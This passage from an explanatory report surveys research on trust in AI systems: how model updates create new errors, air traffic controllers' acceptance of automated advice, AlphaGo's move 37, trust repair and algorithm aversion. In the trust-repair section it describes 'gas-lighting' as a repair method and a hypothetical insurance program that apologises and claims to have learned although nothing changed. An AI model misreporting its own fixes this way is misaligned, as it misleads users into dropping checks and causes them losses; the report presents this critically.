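Bansal and colleagues then tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and compared the two over 500 runs for each task. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a small neural network. The accuracy figures below are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5.

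| Task | Classifier | Old version | New version | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

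In the worst case, the new version failed on 60 per cent of the cases the old version got right, a compatibility of 0.40. This could only happen because the classifiers were weak. If two versions are each right in more than 62.5 per cent of cases, the new one doesn't make enough errors to push compatibility that low. The old versions had also learned from very little data. These results from 2019 show that retraining for accuracy does not ensure compatibility, but they are weak evidence of how compatible a modern update is likely to be.

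### Language models

Researchers have since made the same comparison for language models. They often call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of four families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each row of this table gives the range over the same five updates. The last column is one minus compatibility.

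| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in every one the new version got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. Google's Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on MMLU-Pro but lost about a quarter of the older model's right answers. The 55 per cent figure comes from an update of Mistral, whose older version had only 449 right answers on MATH. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used an explicit reasoning phase. More accurate models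 make fewer errors, so they may lose a much smaller share of right answers when updated.

Some of these losses occur because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question can be right before an update and wrong after it without having forgotten anything. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to correct for this. With four options, a guesser is right once for every three times it is wrong, so the number of lucky answers is about a third of the number of wrong ones. On GPQA, Gemma 1.1 got 127 questions right and 321 wrong, which suggests 107 lucky answers. Gemma 2 was wrong on 64 per cent of the questions, so luck alone could account for about 69 losses. The actual number was 60, so this update's loss rate, the highest on GPQA, may reflect no loss of knowledge.

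Correcting for lucky guesses matters less on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options. Alibaba's Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, and luck would explain about 110 of those losses. A user who relied on a lucky answer would still be worse off without it, but nobody can learn to predict a model's errors reliably from its guesses.

Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but accuracy reliably improved on 11.0 per cent of questions and reliably fell on 10.3 per cent. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average rose by 2.8 points, with reliable improvements on 15.3 per cent of questions and reliable declines on 12.7 per cent. In the Llama comparison, a single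 run per question missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were not reliable.

"Reliably" is too strong a word for some of these changes. A question counted as changed if the number of right answers in ten runs differed by two or more. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten runs with the same model will differ by at least that much about half the time. For the Qwen update, the number of worsened questions was within the range Cacioli got by shuffling the version labels at random. But the typical change was much larger than two answers in ten, so noise is unlikely to explain most of them.

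The gains and losses also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen3 got worse in law. A physicist who switched to Llama 3.1 because of its higher average would have chosen the worse version for physics.

Harmon and colleagues found milder losses when they compared almost 30 models before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant, a specialist or a reasoner. The losses were mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally lost less. Some apparent losses were changes of format. A model trained on code would wrap its answer in a program, or give a number when the question asked for a letter, so the scoring could miss a right answer. A person might still find the answer in such a reply, but software that expects a letter would not.

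### Whether new errors fall where people have stopped checking

The doctor's update was harmful because the new errors fell on patients she no longer checked. Sheng and Lu did not study users, but they tested whether the correct answers lost in the update were ones the old version had given with low confidence. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence predicted these losses with scores between 0.74 and 0.84, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who checked the old version's least confident answers would already have been checking many of those that the update broke.

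On HumanEval the scores were between 0.44 and 0.64, so new errors in code were almost as likely among the answers in which the old version had been confident as among the others. Each update introduced only 10 to 17 new errors on HumanEval, so the scores are imprecise. But if the pattern holds, programmers, like the doctor, face new errors in places where they had good reason to relax.

The new version's own confidence can help a user find errors but not find what has changed, because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. On MMLU-Pro, confidence predicted losses well (0.82 to 0.85) among questions that the old version had got right, but a user doesn't know which questions those are. Over all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

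These studies compare versions with different names, so users can at least see that something has changed. A provider can also change the model behind a product and keep the name. Cacioli cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy in identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023. This is old evidence about a single task. It also differs from the doctor's case because average accuracy fell, so anyone who repeated the test would have noticed, although the unchanged name gave users no reason to repeat it.

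### Limiting new errors in language models

Developers can try to make a new language model keep the old one's right answers. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that fit a general model to one task. Developers have to retrain the adapters when they replace the general model, and the researchers found that this made some previously right answers wrong, even when the training procedure stayed the same. They therefore trained the new adapter further, pulling it towards the new version's predictions where it predicted the next piece of text correctly and towards the old version's where it didn't. This cut newly wrong answers by up to 40 per cent, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

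*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that instead caps the share of newly wrong cases in advance, either at zero or at a small fixed number. With a penalty such as λ, developers choose how heavily to penalize new errors and then find out how many they get. A cap lets them choose the number directly, although in practice the earlier work turned the cap back into a penalty to train the model. *Multimodal Abstention* applies the idea to a model that answers questions about images and learns to decline unanswerable ones. Such a model may also start declining questions it used to answer correctly, so the method sets the threshold for declining according to how many right answers would be lost on images held back from training.

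Updating an image classifier is most likely to introduce new errors when developers add categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). A classifier chooses the category with the highest score, and added categories shrink the margin by which the right one wins. A small shift in the scores can then turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the paper's method trains the new model to preserve the old model's margins.

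Evidence on mixing the two versions' weights is less consistent. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites work by Schumann and colleagues, who proposed averaging the old and new weights to reduce newly wrong answers while keeping the gains. Harmon and colleagues tried mixing on three language models, but it did not reliably prevent losses. For two of the three, even a small share of the old weights made the model worse. They suggest their versions may have differed too much for mixing to work.

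None of these methods covers a system whose parts come from different suppliers. *RAGFlip* measures which queries start failing after developers replace the *retriever*, the component that finds documents for a language model to use in its answer. Because the new retriever comes from an outside supplier, developers can't train it to match the old one and can only test which queries it breaks.

Developers can also keep the old version running and use it for risky cases. Sheng and Lu simulated this by sending the old model the 10 per cent of questions that seemed most likely to go wrong after the update. In three cases that used signals comparing the two versions, this repaired between 27 and 31 per cent of the newly wrong answers. But the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, so the method clearly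 helped in only one case. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, which probably makes the method look better than it would be in use.

### When checking is cheap

The argument for compatibility depends on people using a mental model to decide what to check. If checking takes almost no time or effort, they can check everything, and it hardly matters where the errors are. Bansal and colleagues' definition covers this case, because every update is locally compatible with a user who never trusts the system.

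In the game, the harm from an incompatible update depends heavily on how much players earn by checking. Checking gives a perfect answer but earns nothing, so players earn more on average by accepting Marvin's advice whenever it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. If checking earned 3.9 cents, accepting would be better only above 99.5 per cent. Players would then check nearly everything, and an incompatible update would cost them very little.

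A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can run them on every piece of code the system writes, and they will catch a new error as readily as an old one. But tests are seldom complete, and the programmer still needs a mental model of when the system errs for whatever they do not cover. A doctor who learns the outcome weeks later and needs time to make her own assessment has no quick way to check the system. A system meant to save its users the work of checking loses much of its value if they have to check everything, so compatibility matters most where the system saves them the most work.

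### When compatibility preserves old behaviour

Rewarding compatibility may also keep a system from improving. Bansal and colleagues' preferred loss avoids the most obvious form of this because it protects only right answers and doesn't encourage the new version to repeat mistakes. But the training data determines which answers count as right. If a hospital changes the criteria for its support programme and the developers relabel their data, an outdated answer counts as an error and loses its protection. If they don't relabel it, any retraining will teach the outdated answer, and the extra weight on old successes will reinforce it.

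Echterhoff and colleagues go further and argue that when both versions are wrong, it is better for the new one to make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned how to cope with it. For example, a clerk whose software always swaps the day and the month on foreign forms may learn to swap them back without looking. If a new version gets the year wrong instead, the clerk will still swap the day and the month, adding a second error.

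If the new version gets the date right, the same habit will lead the clerk to change a right answer into a wrong one. The update could cause such errors and still be globally compatible, because the compatibility score covers only cases that the old version got right. Keeping the old mistake would prevent these errors, but the software would never be fixed. Telling the clerk about the change would be better. Echterhoff and colleagues' argument is stronger when the new version can't give the right answer.

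Making an update compatible can also make it less accurate, and the loss of accuracy lasts longer than the disruption that compatibility prevents. The developers might instead release a compatible version that is 97 per cent accurate, with 30 errors in 1,000, all on younger patients. The doctor would miss no errors from the first day, but she would have to check 600 patients in every 1,000 for as long as she used it. With the 98 per cent version, she would miss 20 errors in every 1,000 patients until she learned the new boundary, and would then need to check only 400. The compatible version is better if missed errors are serious, if she relearns slowly, or if another update is due soon. A colleague who joins the hospital after the update has no habits from the old version, and would be better off learning the more accurate version from the start.

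## Correct behaviour that the operator cannot explain

An update can disturb people's trust even if it introduces no new errors, because users may mistake an unexpected correct answer for an error. The same can happen with an unchanged system if it solves problems differently from the people who work with it.

Automation can produce an output that is right by the task's own standard but that the operator did not expect and sees no reason for. Air traffic control has a clear standard, which is to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose a controller would solve a conflict by slowing one aircraft, and the software advises turning the other. If the turn keeps them far enough apart, the advice is correct. But the controller has to accept or reject it before seeing the result, when it looks just like a mistake.

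### Where the surprise comes from

The system may have more information than the operator. The National Academies committee judged that people may distrust an AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have, even if it performs well. The committee offered no data on how often this happens. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, expects future air traffic software to plan further ahead and over a larger volume of airspace than controllers do, without showing them everything it took into account. A turn that seems pointless to one controller might prevent congestion in the next sector.

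The system may also use a different strategy from the operator's, even when both have the same information. For example, software might always choose the shortest safe route, while a controller prefers to set two aircraft on diverging courses because that guarantees they will stay apart. Both solutions are correct, but the controller may understand the software's advice and still not see why anyone would choose it.

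Finally, the system may have learned something since the operator last understood it. Developers can check for this by running the previous version on the same case, but operators rarely can. The air traffic control experiments described below did not test this cause, because their advice came from recordings, scripts or models that researchers had finished training. They show how people react to an unfamiliar strategy, which is only part of what happens when a familiar system changes.

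### Who is right when they disagree

Whether it is a mistake to distrust a surprising answer depends on how accurate the system is compared with the operator. Take a task with two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a claim. The operator is right 90 per cent of the time without help, and the system's errors are independent of the operator's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *a* is the system's accuracy and *h* the operator's, the chance that it is the system is

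*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

| System's accuracy | Disagreements in 1,000 cases | System right | Operator right | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 220 | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 140 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 99% | 108 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

When an operator disagrees with a system that is 95 per cent accurate, some doubt is justified, because the disagreement lowers the chance that the system's answer is correct from 95 to 68 per cent. But overriding the system would still usually be a mistake. If an update then lowers the system's accuracy to 85 per cent, an operator who has learned to give way will be wrong in 61 per cent of disagreements. If the update instead raises its accuracy to 99 per cent, an operator who always overrides it will lose nine percentage points of accuracy. An update can therefore change the right response to the same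 surprise.

These figures have to come from the kind of case at hand. In the insurance example, retraining raised the software's accuracy on foreign claims from 60 to 80 per cent but left its overall accuracy unchanged. If a clerk is right about 70 per cent of foreign claims, the share of disagreements in which the software is right rises from 39 to 63 per cent. The clerk should now accept the software's answer on foreign claims, where overriding it used to be better.

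The operator's confidence also varies from case to case. If the operator is 99 per cent sure of an answer, and has good reason to be, a system that is 95 per cent accurate will be right in only 16 per cent of disagreements. If the operator is 60 per cent sure, the system will be right in 93 per cent.

The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic, since some cases are hard for everyone. If the operator also errs on every case that the 95 per cent system gets wrong, the system is right whenever they disagree. If they never err on the same case, the system is right in 67 per cent of disagreements. The more accurate of the two is always right in most disagreements, because they score equally on the cases where they agree. The National Academies quote a related point from Chiou and Lee, that calibration does not matter when the person and the machine perform very similarly. In that situation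 they seldom disagree, so it makes little difference whose answer is used.

A surprise is also evidence about the system. Suppose an operator thinks a new version is equally likely to be 95 or 85 per cent accurate. The worse version would cause more disagreements, so a single disagreement raises the chance that the operator has the worse one from 50 to 61 per cent. If the operator later learns that the system was right, the better version becomes slightly more likely, at 53 per cent. An operator who never learns the outcome can therefore reasonably lose trust in a system because of a correct answer.

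### Controllers and their own solutions

Air traffic controllers can disagree with their software even when both are right. Westin studied whether controllers are more willing to accept advice when the system solves a problem the way they would. He calls this match *strategic conformance*.

The experiment was part of MUFASA, a European research project. Sixteen professional controllers at Shannon, in Ireland, first solved conflicts between aircraft by hand in two-minute simulations. About two weeks later, they met the same conflicts again, with advice that they believed came from automation, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of it. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. Westin rotated the traffic and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not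 recognised their own work.

They accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also agreed more strongly with their own solutions and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Since the colleagues' solutions were workable too, the gap in acceptance is good evidence that an unfamiliar strategy can lead people to turn down sound advice.

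But controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* gives 61, but 64 fits the percentages in Westin's thesis.) They rejected about 43 per cent of their colleagues' solutions. If controllers normally reject a quarter of even familiar advice, the unfamiliar strategy accounts for only about 18 of those 43 percentage points. Rejecting advice was also easy in this experiment, because Westin had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to find their own.

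Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advice in heavy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, people may accept advice because they are too busy to object, and a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that they trust the system.

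### Why people reject their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, examined why controllers had turned down their own solutions. They tested whether controllers solve the same conflict differently from one time to the next, whether they are biased against advice from machines, and whether the display had kept them from understanding the advice. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees.

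Each controller solved one conflict four times by hand. The researchers classified the solutions in four ways, including by the choice of aircraft and by which one passed behind the other. Ten controllers were consistent all four times on at least one classification, but having four classifications makes it easier to find a consistent pattern. On the classification the researchers found most convincing, 11 controllers clearly preferred to steer an aircraft either behind or in front of the other, and three did each twice. If all 14 had chosen at random, about five would have split evenly, so this result alone is weak evidence of steady habits.

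In a later analysis of all the manual solutions, Westin found that controllers were consistent in their broad approach but not in details such as the direction or exact angle of a turn. A replay could therefore reproduce a solution whose details the controller would no longer choose. The controller might also have remembered it as a poor solution. Some of MUFASA's supposed replays were averages of several earlier solutions, so controllers may sometimes have rejected a manoeuvre they had never made.

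The researchers learned almost nothing from their test for bias against machines. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from another controller or from automation, and accepted 19 of the 20 pieces. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer, though the solutions were identical. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

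The nine trainees used two displays, one showing more of the possible headings and speeds at once. They said this display made the advice easier to understand, but they did not accept more of it. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. This difference is in the same direction as in MUFASA, but it is only two decisions and was not statistically significant.

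### Advice from trained models

MUFASA replayed recordings because no software could yet imitate an individual controller. The later MAHALO project tried to build such software. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a test of it with 34 controllers. The analysis covered 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

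The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they received three kinds of advice. Personal advice matched the individual controller's habits, group advice matched the habits of the controllers as a group, and optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of those habits. The display also had three levels of detail. The first showed only a line for the new heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added a written explanation that included the planned distance between the aircraft. Each controller saw every combination of advice and display in two different conflicts.

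The type of advice affected how strongly controllers agreed with it, but not in a consistent direction:

| Controllers and conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal, group | Optimised |

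In conflict A, the Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice, which took no account of their habits. This is weaker evidence against strategic conformance than it appears, because they also rated that advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice. The personal advice had evidently failed to capture how they worked. There was too little data to train a stable model of each controller, so the researchers built the personal advice from patterns in that controller's six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers varied their solutions. MAHALO therefore shows how hard it is to imitate an individual controller, and is a weaker test of whether a good imitation would help.

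The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy the software proposed an early, small turn that left about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft. In Sweden it intervened later than most of the controllers would have, and left about 10.5. A controller's opinion of optimised advice may therefore depend heavily on what the developers chose to optimise.

Westin and colleagues compared controllers whose usual distance was close to that of the optimised advice with controllers whose usual distance was further from it. The first group generally responded more favourably, but this evidence is suggestive at best. Seven measures in 12 conditions gave 84 comparisons, of which 11 showed significant differences, and chance alone would produce about four. One of the 11 went the other way, with higher agreement among the controllers whose usual distance was further from the advice.

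Showing controllers more information had no significant overall effect, though their responses were slightly less favourable. The researchers' explanation is that seeing the intended distance also showed controllers how far it was from the one they preferred. Explaining a strategy more clearly to someone who objects to it may only confirm the objection. The researchers conclude that a display should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, whether or not they then accept more of it.

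*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws a stronger conclusion from the same project. It calls a system "confusing" when it does the right thing but the user does not understand why, and argues that users do not need transparency as long as the system does the right thing. But "right" here means what the controller would have done, so the argument covers only advice that the controller already expected. It does not show that people can do without an explanation when correct advice surprises them, and the same guidelines recommend explanations most strongly when the system and the person disagree. With a system that learns, the operator also needs a way to tell whether it is still doing the right thing.

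### A display that reveals the alternatives

A more revealing display might help people tell surprising advice from faulty advice. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested this with 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology who knew the basics of air traffic control but had never worked as controllers. Software advised the participants how to solve conflicts or direct aircraft to their exits, and carried out its advice after 30 seconds unless they rejected it.

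All participants could open a diagram around an aircraft that showed which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. For half of them, the display also linked each danger zone in the diagram to the aircraft that caused it. This link mattered because the diagram and the advice used positions that the aircraft themselves broadcast, which could be wrong, while the radar screen showed their true positions. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. The participants knew that such errors could occur but not which aircraft would be affected.

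In complex traffic, the group with the links correctly diagnosed the fault more often, a difference that was barely statistically significant, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Only six of the 16 participants followed the strategy the researchers had expected, which was to inspect each piece of advice and then judge it. The other ten, who included most of the group with the links, tried to gain control of as many aircraft as possible. The simulator let them steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice, so they pressed accept or reject to gain control and then steered the aircraft as they wanted.

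They did this whether or not there was a fault. Participants as a whole gave about 20 per cent more commands than necessary in the runs with a fault, and about 55 per cent more in the runs without one. Borst and colleagues suggest that the links let people see solutions besides the one the software proposed, and so gave them more reasons to prefer their own. A display that helps people check advice may therefore also lead them to override sound advice.

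The experiment does not establish that the display caused people to take over. Some participants without the links also took over, and the group with the links gave fewer commands in total, though not significantly fewer. With eight people in each group, a few keen participants could account for much of the difference. The simulator's rule about manual control also encouraged taking over, and would have frustrated anyone who wanted to solve a conflict by moving the other aircraft.

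### AlphaGo's move 37

The controllers in these experiments could at least see that an unfamiliar solution would keep two aircraft apart. A surprising decision is harder to judge when even experts can't work out its consequences. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. According to its developers, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Most experts came to see the move as strong only as the game developed, and AlphaGo won.

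The experts had good reason to doubt the move at the time. They had long experience of the game, AlphaGo had only a short public record, and a move that strange would have been poor in most games between people. AlphaGo went on to win the match by four games to one, and with each win, an equally surprising move should have given the experts less reason to doubt it.

However, a system with a good record can still make surprising moves that are mistakes. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee played an unexpected move, and AlphaGo answered with a series of moves that also looked strange to experts but really were mistakes. An observer who had learned from move 37 to trust whatever AlphaGo did would have wrongly taken them for good moves.

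A player can win a game of Go despite a bad move, so even the result is weak evidence of whether a single move was good. Go experts can make up for this by analysing the position afterwards for as long as they like. But an air traffic controller who rejects a piece of advice and solves the conflict another way never sees what the advice would have done.

### What copying the operator gives up

Designers could avoid many of these surprises by making a system act as its operator would. MUFASA gives some reason to think that people would then accept more of the system's advice. But an operator gains little from a system that adds nothing to their own judgement. A Go program that only imitated human players, for example, would almost never have played move 37.

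In the two-option task, a perfect copy of the operator would be right 90 per cent of the time and would never disagree with the operator, who would catch none of its errors because both would make the same ones. A system that is 95 per cent accurate and makes independent errors would disagree with the operator in 14 per cent of cases. When the two agreed, their shared answer would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the copy. A system that gives a useful second opinion will therefore sometimes surprise the operator.

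Copying can also create overtrust. Westin warns that tailoring a system to its user can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. An operator may take familiar solutions as a sign of reliability, when they show only that the system solves problems the way the operator does. Westin and colleagues accept the criticism that strategic conformance will sometimes reproduce human errors. They also point out that controllers hand over traffic to each other and need to understand what a colleague has been doing. Software that works differently for each controller could make this harder.

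Copying the controller is easier to justify when several solutions meet the standard about equally well. If turning either of two aircraft would be equally safe and cause the same delay, the software may as well choose the one the controller would. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system look for the best solution first, then adjust it to the person where feasible and appropriate. They suggest personalising the distance between aircraft. A controller who prefers a wider margin would get it, but detours would be somewhat longer. They believe that letting controllers adjust advice is worth a slight loss of performance, but this is a judgement, and they recommend measuring how well personalised systems perform.

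Westin and colleagues propose that a new system begin by giving advice that matches the controller's own habits, then move towards better solutions as trust grows. This would let people gain experience with a system they might otherwise refuse to use. The idea has not been tested, however, and the controller's early trust would rest on advice that was easy to accept because it was familiar. That trust would be poor evidence of how the system performs once it departs from the controller's habits. If it departed from them gradually, each surprise might also be too small to make the controller revise that trust, as often happened with small surprises in Biswas and colleagues' data.

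## How trust is lost after errors and won back

A plain mistake gives users better reason to lower their trust than a correct but surprising answer does. To regain that trust, the system's makers may apologise, explain what went wrong, promise that it will not happen again, or correct the fault. Researchers call all of these *trust repair*, but only some give users a reason to expect better results.

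### Repair and recalibration

In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) define trust repair as an effort to make someone more willing to trust. They call the opposite *trust dampening*, such as warning people that a system may perform badly in current conditions. They intend repair for people who trust too little, but it can also raise trust that was already accurate. Their list of repair methods includes blaming someone else and "gas-lighting", which means stating that no error occurred.

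A successful repair can therefore leave the user worse off. After retraining, the insurance software described earlier correctly sorts 93 per cent of routine claims and 80 per cent of foreign ones. Suppose a check costs £3 in staff time and catches any error, while an uncaught error costs £30. Errors then cost an average of £2.10 per unchecked routine claim and £6 per unchecked foreign claim, so checking saves money only on foreign claims.

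Suppose a clerk spends £600 a month checking 200 foreign claims. After one embarrassing error, the software displays an apology and a message that it has learned from the mistake, although nothing in it has changed. The clerk feels reassured and stops checking. Forty errors a month now get through and cost the employer £1,200, which is £600 more than the checking did. If the apology were judged by a survey of the clerk's trust, it would still appear to have succeeded.

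The same apology could help a colleague who was so alarmed by the error that they also began checking all 800 routine claims, which wastes £720 a month. If the apology led the colleague to stop checking altogether, it would save the £720 but lose £600 on foreign claims. A message that the software is reliable on routine claims but still gets one foreign claim in five wrong would save the £720 without losing the £600.

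### A few confidently wrong answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to measure how long a short run of bad answers affects trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a stated confidence from a simulated AI system. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

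Normally the system was right 70 per cent of the time. Its confidence was between 45 and 85 per cent when it was right and between 20 and 55 per cent when it was wrong. The best rule was to accept any answer with a confidence of at least 45 per cent, which would give the correct judgement about 91 per cent of the time. A control group that saw only normal answers judged 89 per cent of them correctly. For another group, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong but had a confidence of 70 per cent or more. This group judged 78 per cent of answers correctly and bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group.

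Other participants saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell much less than those of participants who saw confidently wrong answers, but they later earned only 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for that group and 5.2 for the control group. Measuring only trust would have missed most of this harm.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

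| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

In the groups that saw five or more confidently wrong answers, people got better again at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their bets hardly recovered. After question 40, people who had seen five such answers were almost as accurate as the control group. Smaller bets account for roughly four-fifths of the difference in the two groups' expected earnings. But bets are a rough measure of trust, because they also depend on people's confidence in their own judgement and their willingness to take risks.

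Some of this caution was reasonable, because nobody told the participants that the fault was over. By the end, they would have seen about 14 right answers and 5 wrong ones with a confidence above 70 per cent. Someone judging by that record would expect about one confident answer in four to be wrong, even though every such answer since question 15 had been right. The game also took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

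### How far the damage spreads

Dhuliawala and colleagues then mixed trivia with mathematics and put all the confidently wrong answers in one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, even though the system had performed normally there.

Whether errors on one task should make people distrust a system on another depends on what the tasks have in common. If the same model answers both mathematics and trivia questions, and estimates its confidence in the same way for both, its errors in mathematics are some evidence about its reliability on trivia. If the product sends the questions to separate models, those errors are much weaker evidence. Users often can't tell which is the case, because both arrangements can have the same interface.

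Distrust can also spread from one machine to another, as de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) report in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*. In an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, people supervised four drones with software that classified images. For some participants, one drone's software was right 70 per cent of the time and the software on the other three was always right. When these participants had information about each drone's accuracy, they checked the faulty one most, but they also checked the perfect ones more than participants whose drones were all perfect. Combining the information with training gave the best results, so knowing which machine is faulty helps but may not be enough to confine distrust to it.

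Trust may also carry over between the steps of a task. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite a finding by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves that this can happen when users can evaluate some steps but not others. A user who sees an error in a step they understand might therefore lose trust in one they cannot check.

### Algorithm aversion

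People sometimes choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this *algorithm aversion* and found it in people who had seen the algorithm make errors. It concerns how people treat an algorithm's errors compared with a person's, which distinguishes it from negativity bias, in which people give failures more weight than successes.

Participants in that research thought algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but much worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If an algorithm never changes, they are right about the learning and may reasonably expect its errors to continue. It can still be the better choice if it makes fewer errors than the person does.

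Giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This option makes people rely more on the algorithm without improving it, so whether the option helps depends on how good the forecasts are and how people change them.

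### Watching an algorithm improve

If people avoid algorithms partly because they think algorithms can't learn, seeing one improve should make them more willing to use it. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Watch Me Improve* with 452 online participants, who forecast how many calls a call centre would receive. Each made eight practice forecasts, then a ninth that determined their bonus. In the ninth round they gave an estimate, saw an advisor's estimate, and could revise their own. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, the share of the gap between the two estimates that a participant closed by revising. Someone who moved from 5,000 to 5,400 after seeing an estimate of 6,000 gave the advice a weight of 40 per cent.

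The advisor was either an "industry expert" or "prediction software". Some participants saw its advice only in the ninth round. Others also saw its forecasts during practice, along with the true number of calls. The errors in those forecasts either stayed about the same or shrank from round to round.

| What people had seen of the advisor | Weight given to the expert | Weight given to the software |
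|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 58% | 75% |
| Steady errors, averaging 5.5% | 64% | 40% |
| Errors shrinking from 12% to 4.5% | 55% | 64% |

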